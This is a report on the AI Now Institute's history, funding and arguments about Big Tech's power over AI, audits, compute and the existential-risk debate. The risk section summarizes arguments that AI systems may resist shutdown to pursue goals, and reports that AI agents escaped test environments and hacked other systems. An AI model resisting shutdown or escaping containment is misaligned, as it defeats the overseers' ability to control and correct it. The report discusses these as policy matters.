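# The AI Now Institute as an independent organization, 2022 to 2025

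## From a New York University center to an independent institute

The AI Now Institute is a policy research organization in New York that studies artificial intelligence and the companies that build and sell it. Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker founded it at New York University (NYU) in 2017, and it has operated independently since mid-2022. Its co-executive directors are Amba Kak, a lawyer by training, and Sarah Myers West, who has a doctorate in communication. Its team page lists 21 people, twelve of whom are fellows, advisers or people in residence.

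West summarized AI Now's argument in a profile for the Ford Foundation. Building AI today requires huge amounts of data and the computing power to process it, and the very few companies that have both gain great economic and political power. AI Now concludes that governments should confront that power directly, since checking AI products one at a time for errors or bias leaves it in place. It made this case in its 2023 report, *Confronting Tech Power*, and Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) returned to it in *Artificial Power*. AI Now usually uses "Big Tech" to mean Google, Apple, Facebook (now Meta), Amazon and Microsoft.

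This report uses terms from competition policy and the AI industry. Antitrust, which Europeans call competition law, is the law against monopolies, harmful mergers and other conduct that stifles competition. Hyperscalers, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, run cloud data centers on the largest scale and rent computing power to other firms. A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data that can serve many uses, such as the models behind ChatGPT. Frontier labs are the few companies that build the most capable of these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Google is both a hyperscaler and, through DeepMind, a frontier lab, which is the kind of overlap that AI Now objects to.

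Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Many people at the frontier labs take it seriously. AI Now wants to focus attention on what companies are already doing with AI, and wrote in 2023 that the subject should not be treated as "a philosophical futurist exercise".

### The NYU years

AI Now began as a 2016 symposium on the near-term social effects of AI, led by Crawford and Whittaker and organized with the Obama White House's science office. According to its *New York University* grant page, the MacArthur Foundation gave $25,000 toward the symposium, then $1.5 million in 2017 in general support for a permanent institute. NYU celebrated the launch on November 15, 2017. Six of its schools took part, including engineering, law, business and education, and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) joined as a partner.

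Both founders had ties to the tech industry, which the institute now keeps at a distance. NYU Tandon's *New Artificial Intelligence Research Institute Launches* introduced Crawford as a principal researcher at Microsoft and Whittaker as the founder and lead of a research group at Google. In describing its 2017 grant, MacArthur said AI Now worked through partnerships "across industry, academia, civil society and affected communities". InfluenceWatch's *AI Now Institute*, a profile from a conservative site that tracks advocacy groups, lists Microsoft Research and Google's AI lab DeepMind among past funders.

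The early research was mostly about bias and civil rights. The footnotes to Whittaker's testimony before the House science committee cited a toolkit for holding public agencies to account for their algorithms, a law review article on how civil rights violations by police corrupt the data used in predictive policing, and a study of gender and race in the AI industry. AI Now also ran workshops for lawyers on challenging automated decisions about jobs, benefits and criminal justice, which MacArthur supported with $15,000 in 2018 and $40,000 in 2019. A 2019 grant from the Sloan Foundation paid for three years of work on the datasets that developers use to train and test AI systems.

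Facial recognition was the area where the young institute could point to change. *AI Now 2018 Report* (Whittaker, Crawford and colleagues, 2018) opened with a chapter on AI and surveillance. San Francisco banned its city agencies from using facial recognition the following May, and other cities followed. In 2023 AI Now credited the bans to pressure from local communities, which seems right, and it's hard to isolate what one research report added. When companies made their own pledges about the technology, Whittaker said this proved that "organizing and socially informed research works", though she doubted that the companies had changed their minds (AI Now Institute, *Big Tech juggles ethical pledges on facial recognition*, press extract).

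### The Federal Trade Commission and the departure from NYU

On November 19, 2021, Lina Khan, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), announced that Whittaker would be her senior adviser on AI and that Kak and West would be senior advisers on AI, all within an "informal AI Strategy Group" (FTC, 2021). The FTC enforces consumer protection and antitrust law, and Khan was known for arguing for tougher antitrust enforcement against technology companies. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Chair Khan Brings on AI Policy Advice From NYU Researchers* (2021) took the hires as a likely sign of more regulatory attention to technologies like facial recognition. The AI Now Institute announced them under the heading "AI Now Team Members on Government Detail", a detail being a temporary loan of staff.

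The loan to the FTC lasted about a year. AI Now later wrote that ChatGPT came out during its people's last month at the agency, which puts the end around December 2022. It also wrote that the experience "helped clarify the path for the work ahead", and the wording of its grants supports this. In 2017 Ford paid $250,000 for the AI Now Institute to establish a Civil Rights Program Associate. In 2019 it gave another $250,000, under the title *Core support for AI Now Institute's Policy Research Program*, to study AI's impact on "rights and liberties". A grant of April 2022 was for research on the "ethical use and regulation" of AI. By March 2023 the purpose had become "diagnosing the harms of unaccountable and concentrated power within the tech industry". Grant descriptions tend to follow what the applicant proposed, so this is a fair record of how AI Now saw its own work. The shift from rights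 to market power came within a few months of the FTC year, though Crawford had already talked about power at the 2017 launch.

The institute left NYU in the middle of 2022. How the separation happened is poorly documented. AI Now describes itself as an independent organization "as of mid-2022," and neither the institute nor the university appears to have published a reason for the change.

Grant records indicate that the move was under way some months before "mid-2022". Ford's last grant to NYU for AI Now ended in August 2021, and MacArthur's $1.5 million grant, which ran for four years and three months from some point in 2017, must have ended by March 2022. Ford's next grant began in March 2022 and went outside the university. Ford Foundation's *Core support for the AI Now Institute/Cadence Project Committee's research* records $170,000 paid to Aspiration, a nonprofit in San Francisco. University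 grants were running out and three senior people were on loan to the government, which may explain the reorganization, but this is a guess.

In 2022, Whittaker became president of the Signal Foundation, which runs the messaging app Signal. She remains AI Now's chief adviser. Crawford no longer had an active role at AI Now by June 2024, according to InfluenceWatch.

The sources disagree about when Kak took over. InfluenceWatch, citing Kak's LinkedIn profile, dates her start as co-executive director to September 2022, when she would still have had about three months left at the FTC. It dates West's start in the same post to August 2018, which cannot be right because the FTC introduced her in 2021 as a research scholar, though 2018 may be when she joined. In May 2023 Wired called West "managing director", in a passage preserved in AI Now Institute's *Joe Biden Wants Hackers' Help to Keep AI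 Chatbots in Check*, and Ford used the same title. Kak was called "executive director" in a July 2023 Guardian article on the AI Now Institute press page and in AI Now Institute's *AI Now's Testimony on Data Minimization* (2023), from October. AI Now Institute's *AI Now Team Updates* (2024), a notice from March 2024, is the first firm statement of the present arrangement, with both women continuing as co-executive directors. Most likely, Kak took charge in late 2022 with West as managing director, and West's title changed to co-executive director in the winter of 2023–24.

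### Money and legal form

AI Now was not at first a separate legal entity. Aspiration acted as its fiscal sponsor, meaning an established charity that receives grants on behalf of a project without tax-exempt status. The institute's website still named Aspiration as its sponsor in November 2025. The US tax authority had by then recognized a new corporation, AI Now Institute Inc, as a public charity in June 2025, according to Holdings' *Ai Now Institute Inc*, a directory entry drawn from official records. Ford paid the new corporation directly in November, and the institute now describes itself as a 501(c)(3), the usual legal form of an American charity. AI Now Institute's *AI Now Team Updates* (2026) introduced a board of directors in February 2026: the technology scholar Lucy Suchman, the journalist Karen Hao and the law professor Veena Dubal. The institute called all three "longstanding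 advisors and supporters", so the board will probably not be very skeptical of its thesis.

AI Now takes no money from corporate donors. It lives on foundation grants, and the larger ones are public:

- Ford followed the $170,000 of 2022 with $575,000 in two installments, in March 2023 and February 2024, again through Aspiration (Ford Foundation's *Core support for AI Now Institute/Cadence Project Committee's research*). The direct payment of November 2025 was $367,500 (Ford Foundation's *General support for research on diagnosing the harms of unaccountable and concentrated* power).
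- MacArthur gave $300,000 in 2025, listed under MacArthur Foundation's *Aspiration*. In February 2026 it announced $2 million more to expand work on national security, in MacArthur Foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI by and for People*.
- Humanity AI, a joint initiative of several foundations, added $500,000 in 2026 (Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*).

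That comes to about $3.9 million since the break with NYU, nearly two thirds of it from 2026. This total does not cover the whole budget. InfluenceWatch also lists the Open Society Foundations, the Mozilla Foundation, the Omidyar Network and Luminate as funders in June 2024, without giving amounts. Holdings has no annual tax return on file for the new corporation.

Refusing corporate money protects AI Now from one specific pressure, since no technology company can threaten its budget over a finding. The institute can call for breaking up Google without risking a Google grant. This protection matters a lot because the institute studies the power of these companies.

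Foundation funding does not make the institute neutral, because foundations have aims too. AI Now says that its grants generally support broad goals rather than particular projects, and that no funder dictates its findings. I have no evidence against the second claim, but funders have little need to dictate findings if they choose grantees who already agree with them.

Ford's grant title presupposes that concentrated power in the industry is "unaccountable" and does harm. John Palfrey, MacArthur's president, said in the Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500M to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* that the stakes were "too high to defer decisions to a handful of companies". An institute with such backers would risk more by finding that competition in AI is working than by finding that power is concentrated. Funding can also influence which topics an institute studies without changing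 its conclusions, and MacArthur's $2 million is specifically for national security work.

According to InfluenceWatch's summary, the conservative Daily Wire put AI Now among several groups funded by the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar that used their influence to place people in the Biden administration's regulatory agencies. The three FTC appointments are public record, but they don't show that a donor arranged them. They are also what one would expect if the chair hired people who shared her views.

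### How the institute works

AI Now mainly produces reports, and its staff then take the recommendations to legislators. Kak testified to a House subcommittee on data privacy in October 2023, and in May 2025 argued before the House Committee on Energy and Commerce against a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. West testified before the Senate Banking Committee on June 16, 2026, five days after a colleague, Katie Wells, appeared before a House subcommittee on worker protection, according to the AI Now Institute list of announcements. Staff members have also addressed city councils in Philadelphia and New York. Invitations to testify are evidence of access to legislators, but little evidence that anyone took the advice.

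The institute also builds coalitions. In July 2025 it helped organize the People's AI Action Plan, a joint statement meant to counter the Trump administration's AI plan. West said in the AI Now Institute's *Trump's artificial intelligence action plan is already stirring debate* that the public should have a voice in "whether and under what conditions" AI is used. In October 2026 the institute co-hosted a People's AI Assembly, where New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, urged officials to hold AI companies accountable. Kak had been on Mamdani's transition team.

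On September 25, 2025, Kak spoke at a United Nations meeting to launch the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a new forum for governments and others. In her remarks, published by the AI Now Institute as *AI Now Co-ED Amba Kak Gives Remarks Before the UN General Assembly* (2025), she backed the independent scientific panel planned alongside the forum and called the state of AI development "incredibly precarious" despite its technical progress.

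Most of AI Now's people come from law, policy and the social sciences, which left it open to the criticism that it did not understand the technology. Hiring Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, as chief AI scientist helped counter that criticism. Safety engineers work out how systems such as nuclear plants can fail and what evidence should be required before anyone relies on them. Khlaaf's first paper for the institute, in October 2024, was about the risks of using commercial AI in the military.

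## "Confronting Tech Power" (2023) and the argument that AI depends on Big Tech

*AI Now 2023 Landscape: Confronting Tech Power* (Kak and Myers West, 2023) set out the argument that AI Now has worked from ever since. Published on April 11, less than five months after ChatGPT's release, the report argued that a few companies have the data and computing power that AI needs, as well as political favor. AI startups therefore end up renting from those companies, licensing from them or hoping to be bought by them. AI Now summarized this dependence in the heading "There is no AI without Big Tech." The report concluded that AI policy has to start with these companies' power.

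Most of this argument is factual and can be checked against evidence since 2023, but its last step is a judgment about priorities. Someone could accept that startups depend on cloud companies and still think AI law should first stop particular harms, such as those caused by a biased hiring tool.

### The three advantages

AI Now argued that the companies with the most data on people's behavior would have an advantage in consumer AI products, and that their recent acquisitions had been adding to it. Elsewhere, the report cited the example of Google's Privacy Sandbox, a plan to limit tracking by other companies in Chrome. AI Now expected the plan to badly weaken Google's competitors while Google kept collecting data from its own users. Google dropped the plan in 2025, so the prediction was never properly tested.

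AI Now has since written more about computing power, or compute, than about Big Tech's other advantages. Large models need specialized chips, data centers and engineers who know how to use them, and companies that buy these on a large scale get more for their money. Only a handful of companies run their own infrastructure. AI Now called AI startups "barnacles on the hull of Big Tech" because they license servers from the big firms and compete to be bought by one. Its clearest example of a company using its position against rivals was Microsoft's threat to restrict access to Bing search data for customers developing potential competitors to OpenAI's GPT-4. The example is good, but it doesn't belong in a discussion of compute, because Microsoft was threatening to withhold data.

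The geopolitical advantage is that governments favor AI companies. AI Now wrote that governments had come to see these companies as national assets that policy should support and never restrain. The companies can use talk of a race with China to argue against antitrust and privacy law, because anything that slows them down seems to help Beijing. "Never" was too strong even then, because strategic importance brings a company restrictions as well as subsidies. US export controls already barred Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, from selling its best ones in China. *Computational Power and AI* (Vipra and Myers West, 2023) described these controls later that year.

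### Priorities and recommendations

AI Now drew four strategic priorities from this analysis. One was to require companies to show that they are not doing harm, rather than leave regulators and the public to find the harm afterwards, as happens now. AI Now compared this to the rules for food, medicine and, after repeated crises, finance. Some uses would be prohibited whatever evidence a company offered, including workplace emotion recognition software, which claims to infer employees' feelings.

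The second priority was to handle privacy, competition and AI policy together, because companies exploit the gaps between them. A limit on data collection, for example, protects privacy and also reduces Big Tech's data advantage. AI Now cited with approval the ban on ChatGPT that Italy's privacy regulator had just imposed under data protection law. The ban lasted four weeks, until OpenAI made some changes, so it was more effective at winning concessions than at stopping a product.

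AI Now also urged advocates to notice when industry adopts their ideas and weakens them. For example, Washington State had passed a facial recognition law, with Microsoft's support, that required audits and stakeholder engagement rather than the ban on police use many campaigners had wanted. The last priority was to look beyond legislation to worker organizing and shareholder pressure. The Sisters of St. Joseph of Peace, a Catholic order, had used shareholder proposals to press Microsoft on human rights and facial recognition.

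The report then made recommendations in seven areas. Audits were the most contested of these. The other six were:

- Data: flat limits on what companies may collect, and merger reviews that treat data as a source of market power.
- Competition: tougher merger enforcement, and passage of the full package of antitrust bills from the 117th Congress.
- Large models: documentation duties for developers, and no exemption for "general-purpose AI" in the EU's AI Act.
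- Biometrics: rules that cover inferences about people as well as identification, including in cars and virtual reality.
- Work: baseline protections from algorithmic management, and a ban on some uses in any context.
- Trade: no clauses in trade agreements that shield source code from regulators or US companies from foreign competition law.

AI Now prefers what it calls bright-line rules, which set fixed limits or prohibitions that apply without case-by-case judgment. This preference explains most of its hostility to audits.

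### The case against audits

An algorithmic audit checks an AI system for problems such as bias or error. By 2023, audits were becoming the standard response to harmful AI in US and European legislation. The AI Now Institute argued against making them the standard response, even though its own early work included a toolkit for algorithmic accountability.

"Confronting Tech Power" first criticized algorithmic audits for lacking an agreed standard for what an auditor should look for. The EU's Digital Services Act tells online platforms to audit for "systemic risks to fundamental rights", which leaves an auditor free to choose the risks that threaten the client least. Deloitte had already proposed using its own methods in the absence of official ones. Cathy O'Neil, who founded one of the first algorithmic auditing firms, said she would never take on an audit of Facebook because its harms were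 too diffuse.

Audits also shift work from the company to outsiders. Rules that give researchers access to company data depend on a supply of well-funded researchers, and they can let the company decide which researchers get it. In 2021 Meta disabled the accounts of NYU researchers who were studying political ads on Facebook.

AI Now's deeper objection was that a company can pass an audit without changing its business. It quoted a question from Ben Gansky and Sean McDonald: "even if a system executes its task perfectly, would it be just?" Companies can treat an audit as a routine expense, which helps explain why they like audits. In 2022 a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce told a House hearing that prescriptive rules were premature and that industry supported voluntary frameworks. AI Now feared that audits would replace bans.

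"Confronting Tech Power" supported some audits. It described audits by journalists and independent researchers as "pivotal in galvanizing advocacy". It also approved of inspections in which a regulator checks a company against a definite legal standard, as Australia's competition regulator did with the travel site Trivago's algorithm.

Defenders of audits can build on that concession by citing *Gender Shades*, a 2018 audit of commercial facial analysis software that found much higher error rates for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini retested the products, the companies named in the 2018 audit had cut those errors sharply. Campaigners for facial recognition bans also used the findings, so in this case measuring a harm helped produce a bright-line rule.

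Sasha Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini agreed in 2022 that existing audits were weak, but drew a different conclusion. They wanted compulsory independent audits against clear standards, with accredited auditors and disclosure of the main findings. Data & Society's *Response to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration’s Request for Comment* (2023) also treated audits as useful but limited tools that need regulation around them.

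Both sides can find some evidence in New York City, which since July 2023 has required employers to publish a bias audit of automated hiring tools. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found 18 that had posted one. The law gives employers a lot of discretion to decide whether it applies to them, so the result might show that audits fail or only that the city wrote a bad law.

AI Now's own first priority requires something like an audit. If a company must show that its product does no harm, someone has to specify the test, run it and check the result. Drug approval works partly because the regulator knows which disease the drug is for, but a general-purpose model has no single use to test. The lack of agreed standards is therefore as much a problem for AI Now's alternative as it is for audits, except where the rule is a flat ban. AI Now argues convincingly that relying on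 audits alone is too lenient on companies. Its argument that effort spent on audits displaces stronger rules is less convincing, since the EU has adopted both.

### Compute and "open" AI

Vipra and Myers West traced AI's dependence on Big Tech through the supply chain. Nvidia designs the leading AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced chipmaking machines. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had 65 percent of the cloud market in early 2023. Training GPT-4, including trial runs, probably cost more than $100 million.

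Cloud companies tie AI labs in early by offering them deep discounts, sometimes together with an investment and before the lab has launched a product. The lab saves money but will find it hard to leave. A startup that doesn't want to train a model can pay to use someone else's, but the leading model providers have cloud partnerships of their own. In *Trust busters come for AI's building blocks*, a DFD newsletter article, Vipra added that compute is a practical focus because regulators find it more concrete than data.

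Vipra and West doubted that public money would fix this. A proposed national computing resource for US researchers would probably have to rent from one of the same cloud companies, and chip subsidies could easily go to already dominant firms. But they also described limits to the cloud companies' power. Nvidia was giving smaller cloud firms such as CoreWeave priority for its scarcest chips because Amazon, Google and Microsoft were designing rival chips. Microsoft signed a deal to rent computing power from CoreWeave.

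Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, gave the argument an economic basis. They concluded that the market for the most capable models tends toward natural monopoly, meaning one firm can serve the whole market more cheaply than several could, because developing a model is expensive and serving each additional customer costs little. Vipra worked on both papers, so this one is not independent support for AI Now's argument. Natural monopoly also complicates the case for antitrust action, because if one supplier is cheapest, breaking it up raises costs. The traditional remedy is to regulate the monopolist like a utility and require it to treat all customers alike.

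In AI Now Institute's *2023 Landscape* (2023), Kak and West questioned whether open models reduce dependence on Big Tech, and said that companies were using "open" loosely. A developer who pays to query a model over the internet cannot see the model itself or its training data. Even a project that publishes all its code still needs computers to run it on. David Gray Widder, Whittaker and West extended this argument in a 2023 paper and then in *Nature* in 2024. They accepted that openness can make AI more transparent and easier to reuse and adapt, but argued that it does not supply the computing power, data and labor that large models need, and that developers of open models still rely on software tools that Meta and Google created.

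The argument that AI depends on Big Tech is right about training. It matters less to a hospital or a small company that wants to run an existing model on its own machines. Open weights (the numbers that determine a model's output, released for download) let such a user run the model without depending on the lab that made it, though the user still depends on chipmakers.

### What regulators found about the partnerships

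The best evidence on dependence comes from a study that the FTC began in January 2024, when it ordered five companies to hand over information about three partnerships. Staff published the results in the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), which also collected the publicly reported sums:

| Partnership | Investment in the AI lab | Lab's commitment to spend on the partner's cloud |
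|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

When a cloud company invests in an AI lab, the lab spends much of the money on that company's servers. One cloud company noted internally that it was risking little, since it could use or resell the servers if its partner ran out of money.

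The staff also found that the cloud companies got more than a financial return. At least one had access to the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them. One lab could not release a new model itself before launching it on its partner's cloud. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had described what would happen if OpenAI disappeared: "We have the people, we have the compute, we have the data". The labs also benefited from discounts, some much larger than those advertised.

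All this closely fits AI Now's description, but the FTC staff did not assess whether any of it was illegal or had reduced competition. FTC chair Khan went further in the press release, saying that such partnerships can "create lock-in" and deprive startups of key inputs. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, supported publication but told readers to skip the section on possible effects on competition, which he called speculation. His criticism had some merit, since the staff had studied only three deals. The Lexington Institute's opinion piece *FTC Investigates AI Collusion* dismissed the study as a "nothing-burger", which is unfair because the study's purpose was to describe the contracts.

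The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) considered the narrower question of whether Microsoft had gained control of OpenAI. The CMA decided in *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) that Microsoft had "a high level of material influence" over OpenAI's commercial policy but did not control it. One important reason was that OpenAI had become less reliant on Microsoft for compute. In January 2025, Microsoft had given up its exclusive right to supply new computing capacity, with some exceptions, in return for the right of first refusal. OpenAI could then pursue Stargate, a data center venture with SoftBank, Oracle and the investor MGX that started with $100 billion.

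The CMA therefore had no jurisdiction, but it stressed that it had not cleared the partnership of competition concerns. Microsoft acknowledged that it had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019. The CMA had not thought the deal worth investigating at the time because OpenAI was selling nothing in the UK, and by 2023 it was too late to review how Microsoft had gained that influence. This supports AI Now's case for examining such deals before harm appears.

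A critic quoted in TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft's $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay* blamed government pressure for the decision. The suspicion is understandable, because the government had replaced the CMA's chair with a former Amazon executive in January 2025, but the change in OpenAI's contract was real. The CMA had closed its two Anthropic cases in late 2024, finding that Anthropic's UK business was too small for the regulator to review Amazon's deal and that Google had not acquired material influence over Anthropic.

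### How far the dependence claim holds

The case against AI Now is that AI labs have more bargaining power than its argument implies. Anthropic took money from Amazon and Google, which compete with each other for its business. Ferguson wrote that AI may be the biggest challenge to Big Tech's dominance since these firms achieved it, and chatbots do compete with Google to answer people's questions. Economists generally care less about how few suppliers there are than about whether customers can switch and new firms can enter, and OpenAI did find other suppliers.

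The spread of Chinese open-weight models is a harder problem for AI Now's argument. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a lab that grew out of a hedge fund, released the weights of a reasoning model that performed nearly as well as OpenAI's best public one. Chinese companies have since become the main source of strong open-weight models, and anyone with enough hardware can run one without an American company's permission. But DeepSeek trained on Nvidia chips, and Alibaba, another leading developer of open models, is China's largest cloud company, so AI still depends on large companies, though on more of them than before.

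Most startups could not afford to move away from Microsoft as OpenAI did, at a cost starting at $100 billion. New terms announced in October 2025 removed Microsoft's right of first refusal, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. A month later, Anthropic committed to spend $30 billion with Microsoft, on top of its arrangements with Amazon and Google. The leading labs have become less dependent on any single cloud company, but they are spending far more on cloud companies as a group.

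AI Now was right that building frontier models depends on a small number of suppliers, but it wrongly expected this to reduce the leading labs to acquisition targets. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has become part of a cloud company, and both now have power of their own that the 2023 report, with its focus on Big Tech, largely did not account for.

### What became of four recommendations

AI Now called for the antitrust bills of the 117th Congress to pass three months after that Congress had ended, so supporters would have had to reintroduce them. Two modest bills from the package had become law in December 2022, raising filing fees for large mergers and giving state attorneys general more say over where their antitrust cases are heard. The best-known bill, which would have stopped the largest platforms from favoring their own products, never got a floor vote. Senators reintroduced it in 2023,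 but it expired again when the next Congress ended.

The EU ended up regulating general-purpose AI models, as AI Now had wanted. An early version of the AI Act had effectively exempted their developers, and AI Now published a policy brief against the exemption on April 13, 2023. The final law, passed in 2024, requires developers to document their models and publish a summary of their training data, with extra duties for the most powerful models. The European Commission's enforcement powers over these developers began in August 2026. It is hard to give AI Now much of the credit, because EU governments had already backed some requirements for these developers in 2022, and ChatGPT's popularity would probably have pushed lawmakers to act anyway.

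The EU's AI Act has banned emotion recognition in workplaces and schools since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons. This partly met AI Now's demand for a ban in every context. European digital rights groups had called for a ban before the 2023 report, and they are more likely than AI Now, which is based in New York, to have influenced European legislators. The US has no equivalent federal law.

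The US government changed its position on digital trade within months. In October 2023 it withdrew its support at the World Trade Organization for rules protecting cross-border data flows and source code. It then suspended the digital part of talks on the Indo-Pacific Economic Framework, the agreement AI Now had named. AI Now was part of a larger campaign for this change. Kak and Myers West thanked Lori Wallach and Daniel Rangel, two trade campaigners who had pressed for it, for comments on the report. The change did not last, and the Trump administration has threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules it considers unfair to American companies.

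## The dispute over existential risk and the AI companies' influence on policy

On May 30, 2023, seven weeks after AI Now published *Confronting Tech Power*, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Many leading researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, also signed it. This was awkward for AI Now, which wanted governments to confront these companies over what they were already doing. Whittaker called the extinction scenario a "ghost story" that was diverting attention from the problems regulation had to solve.

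AI Now claims that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms, advertises AI as all-powerful, feeds an arms race with China, lets frontier labs set the standards for judging them, and narrows the meaning of "safety". It often treats these five claims as one, but some are much stronger than others.

Researchers who worry about extinction argue that developers train AI systems instead of programming them line by line, and can't yet reliably check what goals a system has picked up. They also argue that almost any goal is easier for a system to achieve if nobody switches it off and it has more money and computing power. If companies build systems that are more capable than people and have goals that conflict with ours, we may not be able to correct the mistake. Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told senators that the chance of disaster was in the double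 digits, according to Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*.

Part of this argument now rests on actual incidents. Reuters reported in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed cases of AI agents getting out of test environments and hacking other systems. These were failures of control, though they fell far short of causing extinction.

### Distraction from present harms

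In a 2023 article excerpted by the AI Now Institute, West said that "fear-mongering about future AI harms" can distract from what governments could do now. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested a version of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in the US and the UK. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about its immediate harms or its benefits.

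The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more worried about those risks, but no less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. Participants in every group worried more about these immediate harms than about catastrophic ones. In the University of Zurich announcement, Hoes concluded that debate about long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

This is good evidence about the public, but AI Now's claim is mainly about governments. A survey respondent can worry about two things at once, but a legislator can't use the same hearing time for both. The experiments also measured reactions to a few headlines, which may differ from the effects of years of lobbying and news coverage.

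Groups working on present harms continued to receive money and attention in 2023. That August the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million to the Algorithmic Justice League and $1.1 million to the Distributed AI Research Institute, more than it had given either in 2021. Google searches for AI Now rose after heavy news coverage of extinction risk that spring. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, privacy, fraud and jobs as well as the most powerful models. Because interest in AI of every kind was growing, none of this shows what would have happened without the extinction debate.

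More direct evidence comes from the Senate, where talk of extinction probably didn't crowd out present harms. Between September and December 2023, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer and three colleagues held nine closed-door "Insight Forums" on AI. Only one was about "doomsday scenarios", and the others covered subjects such as work, elections and privacy. More than 65 senators attended the opening forum, where about 60 percent of the guests were prominent figures from technology companies. Apart from the four hosts, only two senators attended any part of the doomsday forum, by Miller's count.

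AI Now mostly blames industry in its account of the forums. When Schumer's group published a policy roadmap in May 2024 that proposed $32 billion for AI research and development, Kak and Myers West called the forums "a stalling tactic". Tech Policy Press described civil society's reaction as almost uniformly negative. AI Now then helped write a "shadow report", *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat* (2024), which EPIC (2024), a privacy group, released with 52 other organizations and advocates. It gathered 206 sources on eleven subjects. According to the report, the Senate had ignored several of these subjects, such as the environment and the treatment of immigrants.

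The shadow report criticized the forums because 41 percent of participants had ties to the tech industry. Miller's count after six forums found the same share, 44 people out of 108, but it also found nearly forty from civil society, a category that included unions and conservative think tanks. The imbalance was worse in some forums, especially the well-attended first one. The shadow report also noted that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent about $64 million on federal lobbying in 2023. Lobbying better explains the lack of legislation than talk of extinction does, because Congress passed no law on extreme risks either.

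Some people who want more action on AI have concluded that warning of extinction is a poor way to get the public's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argued that such warnings had not produced lasting public mobilization, and that concern rises more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, AI Now's message is more effective with the public, but AI Now also has less reason to worry about the warnings of extinction.

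### Bletchley Park and the voluntary commitments

The claim of distraction fits the AI Safety Summit better. The British government held the summit at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2, 2023, and focused it mainly on the dangers of the most advanced models. Three of the four roundtables on risk covered these dangers, and the fourth covered harms to society. Before the summit, AI Now signed an open letter calling it a "missed opportunity" dominated by Big Tech, as described in Open Rights Group's *Letter to Rishi Sunak*.

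Kak went anyway, as one of three civil society representatives at the summit table, according to an article excerpted by the AI Now Institute. Speaking to government leaders and company executives, she repeated AI Now's warning about dependence on a few large companies and asked whose safety the summit was about (Kak, 2023, *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*). Vice President Kamala Harris had made a similar point the day before, saying that present harms also feel existential to the people who suffer them.

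The summit's main practical result was a plan for testing AI models. According to the UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), companies agreed to support independent evaluation of their next models, and Britain launched an AI Safety Institute to do some of this work. Seven companies had also published their safety policies, following voluntary promises to the White House in July. Kak welcomed independent testing but called the agreement "fragile" until legislators wrote it into law. She wanted evaluators to have proper access and legal protection, and companies to face real consequences when a test found harm.

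Kak was right that these arrangements were fragile. On his first day back in office, Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order, which had required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the US also dropped "safety" from its institute's name that June. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking commitments made in Seoul in 2024 by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without timely safety information. PauseAI, a group that campaigns against extinction risk, published their letter. Kak and PauseAI disagree about what to fear most, but both think unenforceable commitments are worth little.

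Brennan and colleagues later complained that the British and American institutes had set many of their testing standards with companies such as Anthropic and Scale AI, or had left the standards to them. The worry about independence is fair, but without a law that compels access, a government can test an unreleased model only if the company agrees, and in 2023 few civil servants knew how to run such tests. Governments need more legal power and more expertise of their own, which AI Now also wants.

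### Advertising, and the fight over SB 1047

Brennan and colleagues argue that people who fear AI and people who sell it both describe a technology with "supreme capabilities". They quote OpenAI's statement that human-level AI could do society almost unimaginable good or damage. In their view, such warnings attract investors and customers, and have done as much as anything to speed up the industry.

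Some history supports them, since people who feared powerful AI helped create two of the companies now building it. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with extreme risks, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who has long worried about extinction, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. But "as much as anything" is still an exaggeration, because ChatGPT became popular and Microsoft, Amazon and Google invested tens of billions of dollars in the two companies for ordinary commercial reasons.

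Much of the industry also rejects the warnings, which makes it hard to see them as industry marketing. Schumer opened the doomsday forum by asking all seventeen participants to estimate the chance of doom. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said afterwards that the people who answered zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest.

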